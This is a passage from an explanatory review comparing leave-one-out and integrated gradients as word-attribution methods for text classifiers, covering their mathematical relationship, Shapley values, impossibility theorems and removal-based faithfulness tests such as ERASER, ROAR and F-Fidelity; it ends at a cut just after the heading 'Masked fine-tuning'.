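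In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) proposed another path near real words and reported better results on almost all measures for sentiment and question answering.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's own method, Sequential Integrated Gradients, addresses a different problem. The ordinary path moves all words at once, so halfway along it the whole text is half missing and may mean something else. The sequential method gives each word its own baseline, the complete text with only that word replaced by [MASK], so only that word's embedding moves along the path. It then adds up the word's contributions and divides all the scores in the text by a common factor.

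Completeness now applies to each word separately. Before the division, the exact score of word *i* is

f(x) − f(x with word *i* masked)

This is the leave-one-out score. Dividing by a common factor does not change the ranking, so with enough steps the sequential method ranks words exactly as leave-one-out with [MASK] does. Leave-one-out needs only two runs of the model to get the same number, and no gradients.

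Enguehard did not include leave-one-out in the comparison, but the results are indirect evidence about it. With [MASK] as the baseline for both methods, the sequential version had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of the nine cases. On BERT with short review sentences, it scored 0.392 against 0.345. Aghababaei and colleagues used zero embeddings for both methods and found an improvement only in comprehensiveness on texts of up to ten tokens. This would fit the weakness of leave-one-out for repeated clues, which short texts seldom contain.

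### Newer paths, and trouble near the baseline

Research on paths has continued, much of it on images. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several proposals, including Guided Integrated Gradients, which moves first along the features with the smallest derivatives, and Blur Integrated Gradients, which runs from a blurred image to a sharp one. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) measures distance by how strongly the model responds and follows the shortest path by that measure. It also proposes a stricter form of completeness that rules out cancellation between features. This requirement probably does not suit reviews such as "superb acting but dull plot", in which words push the prediction in opposite directions.

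*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found a problem at the start of the path in a decoder-only language model, which predicts each token from those before it. With zero embeddings as the baseline, integrated gradients scored the earliest tokens very highly and obscured "Columbia", the word that carried the relevant meaning. At α = 0.01, where the model receives almost no input, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few positions, so they dominated the sum. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest. The diagnosis rests on one example, and integrated gradients did best in one of the paper's 12 larger comparisons, on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Still, the example shows how inputs unlike the training data can distort integrated gradients, even though the method never removes a word from the text.

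### How many steps, and at what cost

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Newer models can also need many steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried 100 to 1,500 and settled on 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen.

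Word rankings stabilize with fewer steps than the attribution values do. When Enguehard went from 50 to 250 steps on BERT, the completeness gap shrank from 0.304 to 0.055, while comprehensiveness only rose from 0.345 to 0.352. Aghababaei and colleagues likewise saw almost no change in removal scores beyond 50 steps, although the gap kept shrinking until about 300. Fifty steps may therefore be enough to rank words in a classifier of this kind, but reporting how much each word contributed requires more. Achara and colleagues warn that a stable ranking can hide inaccurate values.

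Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the backward pass covers every token. *k* steps therefore need *k* passes of each kind, whatever the length of the text, although each pass takes longer on a longer text. The sequential method needs *k* of each for every word. On short social-media posts, Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per text for the sequential method and 0.45 seconds for ordinary integrated gradients.

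Integrated gradients is faster than leave-one-out only if the text is long enough. In one example in *Jacobian Scopes*, a forward pass took 0.069 seconds and a backward pass 0.027 seconds. At that ratio, 50 steps take about as long as 70 forward passes, so integrated gradients would be faster for texts of more than about 70 tokens. With 300 steps, the threshold would be about 420 tokens.

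## What the mathematics says about where the two agree and differ

Leave-one-out and integrated gradients give identical scores for some models and very different scores for others, depending on how the model combines its tokens.

### Additive models

A model is additive if its output is a constant plus a separate contribution from each token:

f(x) = c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_T(x_T)

Here x_i is the embedding of token *i*, and each h_i can be any smooth function. Suppose both methods use the same baseline, so leave-one-out replaces x_i with the baseline embedding b_i. The other terms cancel in f(x) − f(x without token *i*), which leaves h_i(x_i) − h_i(b_i). Integrated gradients gives the same result. The gradient for token *i* depends only on h_i, because no other term contains x_i, so by completeness the token's contributions add up to that difference.

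The two methods therefore agree even if every h_i is strongly curved, as long as integrated gradients adds up a token's numbers instead of taking their norm.

Conversely, if the methods agree on every input, the model is additive. Any function splits into effects of single tokens and interactions between tokens, and an interaction disappears when any of its tokens is at its baseline value. Leave-one-out gives each token full credit for every interaction it is part of, so an interaction between three tokens is counted three times in the total of the scores, whereas integrated gradients counts it once. The totals can match on every input only if there are no interactions.

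A classifier can be additive on one scale and not on another. Suppose each of two words adds 2 to the logit, which is 0 at the baseline. On the logit scale, both methods give each word a score of 2. The probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. On the probability scale, leave-one-out gives each word only 0.10, because the other word alone already raises the probability to 0.88. Integrated gradients divides the total increase of 0.48 equally and gives each word 0.24.

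The two methods are unlikely to agree exactly on a transformer such as BERT. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot represent an additive model on texts of more than one token, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token. Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens, while an additive model takes a sum that changes with each new token. The proof compares texts of different lengths, so it does not rule out additive behaviour when words are replaced with [MASK], which keeps the length fixed.

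### Two words that interact

Let x₁ and x₂ now be single numbers, each equal to 1 when its word is fully present and 0 when the baseline has replaced it. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

In the model f = x₁x₂, both words are needed. A classifier might detect a complaint from "not" and "good" together, but not from either word alone. Removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1. For integrated gradients, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the path. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so each word gets a score of 0.5.

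In the model f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, either word suffices, as "superb" or "wonderful" might in a film review. Removing one word leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives each word 0. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, or 1 − α on the path. Its average is 0.5, so integrated gradients again gives each word 0.5.

Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing one word. But its scores add up to 2 in one model and 0 in the other, although removing both words changes the output by 1 in each. In the latter, both words score 0 because either one alone keeps the output the same. This is the method's familiar weakness with repeated clues, which beam search can overcome with much more computation.

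Integrated gradients scores add up to the right total and correctly show that the model used both words. But removing a single word doesn't change the output by 0.5 in either model. The method also gives the same scores for two models that behave in opposite ways, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether removing a word would change the prediction.

The gap between the two methods grows with the number of tokens that interact. You et al. use the product x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24, for a total of 72. Integrated gradients would give each input a score of 8.

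Leave-one-out can overcount and still rank the inputs in the same order as integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the foreign price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Undoing one change at a time, as leave-one-out would, lowers spending by 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, which adds up to 130.5. Integrated gradients gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 respectively, which adds up to 86. Both methods rank the price first and the amount last.

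### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Applied to text, it adds the tokens one at a time in random order and gives each token the average change in output when it joins. Leave-one-out uses only the orders in which the token joins last, so Sarpong and Commey describe it as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives Guillermo Owen's equivalent formula, in which every other token is present with probability *t* and the Shapley value is the expected effect of adding token *i*, averaged over all *t* from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out is the effect at *t* = 1, where every other token is present.

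Integrated gradients also averages from 0 to 1, but it has every other token present at strength α instead of with probability *t*. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two averages always match only for functions that are the sum of an additive part and a multilinear part, in which no variable is raised to a power. Both two-word models are such sums, so the table adds two functions that aren't. The last one comes from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), where Sundararajan and Najmi computed its integrated gradients and Shapley scores.

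| Function and input (baseline 0, 0) | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) | 215 and 91 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

The third row shows the effect of curvature. When each word is either fully present or absent, x₁²x₂ has the same values as x₁x₂, so leave-one-out and Shapley scores do not change. Integrated gradients gives the first word twice as much credit as the second because it also depends on how the function behaves when the words are partly present. That difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to know what removing a word would do.

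Sundararajan and Najmi see an advantage in the smooth path of integrated gradients. For an image, the method uses dimmer versions of the whole picture, which they consider more realistic than the mixtures of real and black pixels that Shapley values require. For a classifier trained on masked texts, partly masked inputs are probably more realistic, since its training included many of them but no half-strength embeddings. Sundararajan and Najmi also proved that each method is the only one to satisfy its own list of axioms. The lists differ by one axiom, so they don't establish which method to prefer.

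### Why one number per token is not enough

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines a property called sensitivity-*n* that covers both methods. Scores satisfy it if removing any set of *n* features changes the output by the sum of their scores. Leave-one-out satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition. Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity-*N*, where *N* is the total number of features, because this is the same as completeness.

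They proved that leave-one-out, integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and two related methods all satisfy sensitivity-*n* for every *n* only when the model behaves linearly, and that all five then give the same scores. For leave-one-out and integrated gradients, an additive model is enough. Interactions can make the property impossible to satisfy. In the model x₁x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, sensitivity-1 requires each input to score 1, while sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to add up to 1.

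Ancona and colleagues also rewrote leave-one-out as an average gradient along a path on which one feature moves from zero to its real value while the others stay at their real values. In integrated gradients, all the features move together. The same relationship makes Enguehard's sequential method equivalent to leave-one-out.

If the theory holds in practice, leave-one-out should do best when a test removes few features, and integrated gradients should do relatively better as the test removes more. Ancona and colleagues saw this in an image of a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels that leave-one-out ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They also drew 100 random sets of features of each size from each input and compared each set's summed scores with the change in output when that set was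 removed. In all their experiments, the correlation for leave-one-out fell steadily as the sets grew.

One of their text models, a small network for film reviews with word embeddings and a single hidden layer, was almost linear. Its accuracy was 87.3%, matching a more complex recurrent network. All five methods gave equivalent results on it, with correlations near the maximum for almost every set size. The choice of method may therefore matter little for simple classifiers, but this network had no attention layers, so the result may not carry over to BERT.

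### Scores as a simple model of the real one

Another way to compare the methods is to treat their scores as predictions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all fit a linear model to the real one, but for different changes to the input:

- Leave-one-out switches off one randomly chosen feature at a time. It minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the actual fall in output.
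- Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1. It matches the slopes of the two models instead of their outputs.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. If no linear model matches the real model everywhere, scores that fit well for one kind of change fit badly for some other kind. The proof takes the input where the linear model is most wrong and constructs a set of changes that includes it. Those changes may not interest anyone, so the theorem doesn't show that each method is best at something useful, but it does show that we can't call one method the best until we state which changes the scores should predict.

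For inputs that are either on or off, Han and colleagues recommend methods that switch features on and off, including leave-one-out. Masking a word switches it off in this sense. But the two-word models show that the number of words a test removes also matters.

| Model and removal | Actual fall | Leave-one-out predicts | Integrated gradients predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, one word removed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
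| Both needed, both removed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Either suffices, one word removed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either suffices, both removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Leave-one-out has no error when a test removes one word, and integrated gradients has none when a test removes both. If tests remove the first word, the second word, or both equally often, the average squared error in both models is 0.33 for leave-one-out and 0.17 for integrated gradients. Scoring each word 0.67 in the "both needed" model and 0.33 in the "either suffices" model would reduce the error to 0.11.

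Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues prove the general version in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019). They measure the average squared difference between the change in the model's output that the scores predict and the actual change. Leave-one-out minimizes this error when single features are removed, and Shapley values minimize it when random sets of features are removed with a particular weighting of set sizes. When all features are removed at once, any complete method minimizes it. This only weakly supports integrated gradients, which is complete, because a complete method can still credit the wrong tokens.

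Most removal tests use only a method's ranking of the tokens. The token with the highest signed leave-one-out score is, by definition, the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can beat leave-one-out at the first step of a test that removes tokens in the same way. From the second step onwards, another method can do better, for example when the text contains redundant words.

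In their experiments, Han and colleagues explained a small neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They replaced the lowest-ranked features with zero or added random noise to them, and checked which method's choices changed the prediction least. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients were both among the better methods when features were set to zero, and plain gradients did better with noise. The test separated plain gradients from the other two methods but did little to distinguish those two from each other. This may be because the network had few interactions between features, since a linear model predicted life expectancy almost as well (a mean squared error of 0.000098, compared with 0.000082).

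### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved the most negative result about integrated gradients. The result concerns questions about small changes, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. It applies to every method that is complete and linear. "Linear" here means that in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own term. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

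The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies outside the range of small changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

A user might use a score to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. The sensitivity of this decision is the guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour, and its specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. A coin flip also reaches 1, so without further assumptions about the model, the user cannot be sure of doing better than guessing.

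An example with one feature shows the idea behind the proof. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls, reaching 1 at x = 1. Any complete method must give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0), which is 1 in both models. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The full proof adds up such one-feature functions to build models with many features.

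The theorem doesn't formally cover leave-one-out, because leave-one-out isn't complete. But the models in the proof are additive, and for additive models leave-one-out gives the same scores as integrated gradients. The same counterexamples therefore apply to leave-one-out, and it is no better than integrated gradients at showing the effect of small changes to the input.

For text, the usual question is how masking one particular word changes the model's output. Leave-one-out answers this exactly by masking the word and running the model. This follows the recommendation of Bilodeau and colleagues to define the task and then query the model directly. Integrated gradients is not guaranteed to give the exact answer, as the two-word models show, and neither is leave-one-out when several words are masked together.

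The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image data sets, retraining ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments included neither text nor leave-one-out. Direct queries can also require many runs of the model to answer questions about small changes. In one example with ten features, reliable detection took about 20,000 runs.

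Later theoretical work has looked for assumptions that make scores useful again. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines whether an explanation gives a user any information about a model beyond the prediction itself. Common methods do not if the user makes only weak assumptions about the model, but they do if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that only models that are already simple have useful explanations of this kind for every input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes fourteen methods, including integrated gradients, in terms of interaction effects between inputs. Users can then compare how the methods divide the credit for an interaction, but the right division still depends on what they want the scores to predict.

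## Removal tests on ordinary and retrained classifiers

None of the best-known early removal tests on text classifiers included both leave-one-out and integrated gradients, so they could not compare the two. Their results also depended heavily on how they removed words and what they measured.

### Two early benchmarks that disagree

ERASER, the collection by DeYoung and colleagues, contains seven data sets, ranging from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to medical articles of about 4,800. It tested neither leave-one-out nor integrated gradients. Its closest comparison was of LIME, which also removes words, with the simple gradient. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all five of the data sets where the classifier was based on BERT. The gap was widest on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. LIME scored 0.437, the simple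 gradient 0.180 and a random ranking 0.081.

The documents in the other two data sets were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. These classifiers performed poorly, and no ranking had a comprehensiveness above 0.05. A removal test can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones if the model has learned little from the words.

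*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) included leave-one-out, which it calls occlusion, but not integrated gradients. The researchers trained five copies each of BERT and two older types of network on e-SNLI, on ERASER's film reviews and on tweets. They masked the 10% of tokens ranked most important, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. At each step they measured the F1 score, a form of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, then took the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better because it means performance fell sooner. The table shows the results for BERT.

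| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Simple gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Input-times-gradient, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Input-times-gradient, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

Leave-one-out was barely better than random on sentence pairs and tweets, and much worse on film reviews. Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient-based methods are the most faithful. But the last two rows come from the same gradients, and merging them by the mean instead of the L2 norm made the result about 20 points worse on sentence pairs, which is more than the difference between leave-one-out and the simple gradient. Integrated gradients might have done well or badly in this test, depending on how the researchers merged its numbers.

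The test may also have put leave-one-out at a disadvantage, because leave-one-out scored each word by replacing it with the padding token, while the test replaced words with a mask token. Pham and colleagues later showed that such a mismatch can reverse the order of methods. Ordinary fine-tuning also had not taught the classifiers to handle either token. The film reviews are a hard case too, because they average 835 tokens and so probably repeat their clues often. No method clearly beat the random ranking on them, and the gradient scores had a standard deviation of about 9 points between copies of BERT.

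The two benchmarks rank LIME and the simple gradient differently, even on the data sets they share. On both sentence pairs and film reviews, LIME did better in ERASER and the simple gradient did better in the later study. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues deleted at most half of the tokens and tracked the probability of the predicted class, while Atanasova and colleagues later masked up to all of the tokens and tracked F1. The classifiers also differed, so we can't tell which of these choices reversed the result.

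Leave-one-out also fared differently in other tests by Atanasova and colleagues. In one, they checked whether a method gives similar scores for two copies of a network that process a text in similar ways. Leave-one-out did best on this test for the LSTM on all three data sets.

Enguehard's results for the sequential method are also indirect evidence in favour of leave-one-out on ordinary classifiers.

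### Integrated gradients on dementia transcripts

Recent removal tests have also given mixed results for integrated gradients. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) used the method to explain three BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. One is an ordinary classifier, and another is the same but with a sentence about the patient's diagnosis added to the transcript. The third fills in a mask token at the end of that sentence with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia".

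The study ranked the tokens by how strongly they supported a finding of dementia and ran two tests. Deletion masks the top tokens and measures how far the probability of dementia falls. Insertion restores masked tokens and measures how far the probability rises. If the scores are faithful, both measurements should be positive. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

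| Model | Test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Deletion | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | Insertion | 3.7 | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Classifier with added sentence | Deletion | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Classifier with added sentence | Insertion | 2.8 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Model that fills in the mask | Deletion | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| Model that fills in the mask | Insertion | −1.9 | −3.5 | −9.2 |

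For the third model, restoring the words that supposedly supported dementia made the model less likely to predict it. The added sentence can't be the only cause, because the second model received the same sentence and gave positive results. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that the third model's answer may depend on interactions that no single word accounts for. Masking words may also disturb this model especially, because its answer comes from a mask token.

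The evidence is weak even for the ordinary classifier. Masking its top 5% of tokens lowered the probability by only 2.6 points, and masking more tokens lowered it by less. The study did not test a random ranking, so it is unclear whether 2.6 points is more than masking a random 5% would produce. The test set has only 48 transcripts. The study also doesn't fully describe the insertion test. If the starting text lacked only the selected words, restoring them would bring back the original text, and both tests would give the same number. The numbers differ, so the starting text must have lacked other words as well.

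Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde treat the 50% column as a stress test. They warn, citing Hase and colleagues, that a transcript with half its words masked may be out-of-distribution.

### Deleting words or replacing them

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how much a removal test's result depends on how the test removes words. It used seven decoder-only models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, on four tasks: judging the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews, judging the sentiment of long reviews, comparing sentence pairs, and sorting news by topic. The study scored words by attention weights and by gradients. It did not test leave-one-out, and it tested integrated gradients only in a side experiment on BERT.

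The procedure is a form of sufficiency test with a built-in random comparison:

1. Keep the top 20% of the tokens and remove the rest.
2. Calculate how much of the model's original signal remains: (score for the kept tokens − score for an empty text) / (score for the whole text − score for an empty text).
3. Repeat this for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens.
4. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the top tokens beat.

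Suppose a model gives the correct label a score of 0.78 for the whole text, 0.72 for the top tokens and 0.50 for an empty text. The top tokens then retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. Dividing by the full range makes models easier to compare, because removing any tokens changes some models' scores more than others'. The division doesn't affect which of two rankings wins on the same text. A win rate of 50% means the top tokens do no better than random ones, and Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%.

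They removed words either by deleting them or by retrieval infill, which replaced them with words from other texts in the data set, excluding words known to indicate a label. The table gives some of the win rates.

| Model and task | Scores from | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
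| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, short sentences | Attention | 60.6% | 52.4% |

Changing the type of removal took the explanations in the first row from clearly better than random to worse than random, a gap of 44 points. It also changed which method looked better for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention was slightly ahead with deletion and gradients were far ahead with infill. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, it moved the win rate for attention across 55%, the study's threshold for positive evidence. Most gaps were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points on the shorter texts.

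In the comparison with random sets, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had a win rate below 50% with deletion. Gradients were the scoring method in 14 of these. In one example, the gradient picked out "a" in a sentence that praised a film as gorgeous, witty and seductive. Some of the 18 were only just below 50%, such as one at 49.6%, so not all of them are convincing evidence that the explanations were worse than random.

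The win rate for gradients also depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on sentence pairs, it was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time on this three-way task, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

In the side experiment, Basu and Chakraborty tested integrated gradients on BERT with five data sets. The top tokens did not do significantly better than random ones on any text in any data set. Elsewhere the paper describes the method's results on models like BERT as strong, but these figures do not support that.

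But the zeros are weak evidence against integrated gradients. LIME, attention and gradients also scored zero on three of the data sets. The statistical test was also strict. Each text had 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value (roughly, the chance that random tokens would do as well) was 1/101. After the paper's correction for testing 500 texts at once, either no texts could be significant or at least 50 had to be. Integrated gradients could have beaten all 100 random sets on 49 texts and still scored 0%.

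### Removing words and training again

Infill makes the altered text less strange to the model. Another remedy is to train a new model for which such texts are normal. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

1. Train a classifier and use it to score every token in the training and test texts.
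2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in every text with [MASK].
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the top 20%, 30% and so on, and do the same with randomly chosen tokens.

If the new classifiers do worse than those trained on randomly masked texts, the ranking found words that carry information about the label. Unfamiliar input can't explain the difference, since the new classifiers were also trained on masked texts.

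If the retrained classifiers do no worse, the result is ambiguous. Suppose many positive reviews contain both "superb" and "wonderful", and the first classifier relies only on "superb". A faithful ranking puts "superb" at the top and "wonderful" near the bottom. Once the test masks "superb", the new classifier learns to use "wonderful" and performs as well as the first, so the ranking looks useless even though it was right about the first classifier.

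Madsen and colleagues therefore proposed Recursive ROAR, which recalculates the scores after each round of training. The second classifier relies on "wonderful", so a faithful method now ranks that word first, and the next round masks it along with the words already masked. In an artificial problem with four interchangeable clues among 16 features, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, unlike the original version.

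The difference also appeared on real data. One task was to detect diabetes from hospital records, which average about 2,200 tokens and contain many repeated clues. On this task, integrated gradients beat the random ranking for RoBERTa only in the recursive version.

Recursive ROAR still removes 10% of the tokens at a time, because training a new model for each token would take too long. This can leave some repeated clues in place. On the diabetes records, using integrated gradients to mask 10% of the tokens at once (about 51 tokens) lowered RoBERTa's F1 score to 65%, while masking only ten tokens, retraining the model and recomputing the scores after each one, lowered it to 55%.

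### Results for integrated gradients by task

To get one number per task, Madsen and colleagues compared two areas on the graph of performance against the share of masked tokens:

faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

A method scores 100% if its first removals destroy all the useful information, and 0% if it does no better than random. Negative scores mean it does worse than random. The table shows results for RoBERTa and, for integrated gradients, also for an LSTM with attention. The three reasoning tasks use artificial stories, with questions that require information from one, two or three sentences of the story.

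| Task | Simple gradient | Input-times-gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short review sentences | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 | 37.8 |
| Long film reviews | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 | −13.9 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, one sentence | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 | 59.1 |
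| Reasoning, two sentences | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 34.6 |
| Reasoning, three sentences | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 | 25.9 |

On RoBERTa, integrated gradients was the best of the three methods for film reviews and sentence pairs, but scored lower than the simple gradient on the other five tasks. The differences on the hospital records are uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap. On the hardest reasoning task, integrated gradients did worse than random, and the whole interval (about −77 to −10) lies below zero.

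The type of model also made a large difference. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7 with RoBERTa and −13.9 with the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method is best in general, and that integrated gradients is rarely worth the extra computation, which is about 50 times that of the simple gradient. Integrated gradients did better on sentiment than this conclusion suggests.

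They did not test leave-one-out. The procedure needs new scores for every training text in every round, which takes a lot of computation with leave-one-out because it runs the model once per token. The long film reviews alone would take about three million runs per round, since the training set has 17,212 reviews with an average of 181 tokens. Pham and colleagues used retraining with leave-one-out scores, but only to compare ways of removing a word.

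### How retraining can reveal the answer

Retraining can also cause a problem, because the masks can reveal the correct label. Madsen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the word "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews. A method that explains the correct label might rank "and" highly in positive reviews but not in negative ones, so the test masks the word only in positive reviews. A new classifier can then learn that any review still containing "and" is negative, so its performance improves even though it has less text.

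The recursive version can partly fix this, because a faithful method should next rank "and" highly in the negative reviews, and the following round would mask it there. Still, RoBERTa's performance on the hardest reasoning task rose slightly when the share of masked tokens reached 60%. According to Madsen and colleagues, such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

The leak probably affects signed scores more than absolute ones. In a sentiment task with two classes, a word that supports "positive" has a high signed score in positive reviews and a low one in negative reviews, so the test masks it only in the positive ones. Its absolute score tends to be high in both. As the paper defines them, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient are signed, while the simple gradient is absolute. Integrated gradients has two of the study's three negative faithfulness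 scores, and input-times-gradient has the third, with the LSTM on sentence pairs. The leak may therefore partly explain the poor results of integrated gradients on some tasks.

A second limitation is that retraining changes what the test measures. It measures how well a method explains a series of new classifiers with the same design, rather than the particular classifier someone wants to check. The new classifiers may rely on different words, and in the recursive version they also supply the later scores. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a type of model on a task rather than a single trained model.

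### Fine-tuning a stand-in on random masks

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the benefit of retraining without leaking the label. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. Because the removals don't depend on the explanations, the pattern of gaps can't reveal the label. They can also use the same copy to compare all the explanation methods, whereas ROAR needs new models for each method.

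The test then limits how many tokens it removes, so that its inputs resemble those from the fine-tuning. Suppose the stand-in was fine-tuned on texts with up to 10% of their tokens missing, and an explanation highlights 40 of the 100 tokens in a text. The test removes only 10 of the 40, chosen at random, and measures how much accuracy falls on average. A second measure removes tokens from outside the explanation in the same way.

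To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made explanation methods gradually worse by adding random changes, so they knew the correct order of quality in advance. Across images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests did. This shows that it can detect added noise, but it is weaker evidence that it can rank two different methods, such as leave-one-out and integrated gradients, whose errors are systematic rather than random. The limit on removal also has a drawback, because if a review praises a film in several places, removing a random quarter of the highlighted words will often leave some of the praise intact.

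Basu and Chakraborty object that F-Fidelity tests a stand-in, while an audit should examine the model as deployed. They say F-Fidelity shows whether explanations would be faithful if the model understood incomplete inputs. They add that fine-tuning takes hours for each data set, while their own procedure takes minutes.

The objection is fair, but their alternative doesn't fully solve the original problem. In their own example, infill turns a film review into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not a normal sentence. The random sets produce equally odd texts, so the comparison cancels some of the effect, but the model may still react to particular odd combinations for reasons unrelated to lost information. Neither problem would arise if the deployed classifier had learned to accept masked words.

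## A direct comparison on classifiers trained to accept masked words

Madsen and colleagues (2024) compared leave-one-out and integrated gradients on classifiers trained to handle masked words. They used 16 data sets and two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Because these classifiers accept masked text, researchers can run a removal test on the classifier itself, without retraining it or using a stand-in.

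### Masked fine-tuning

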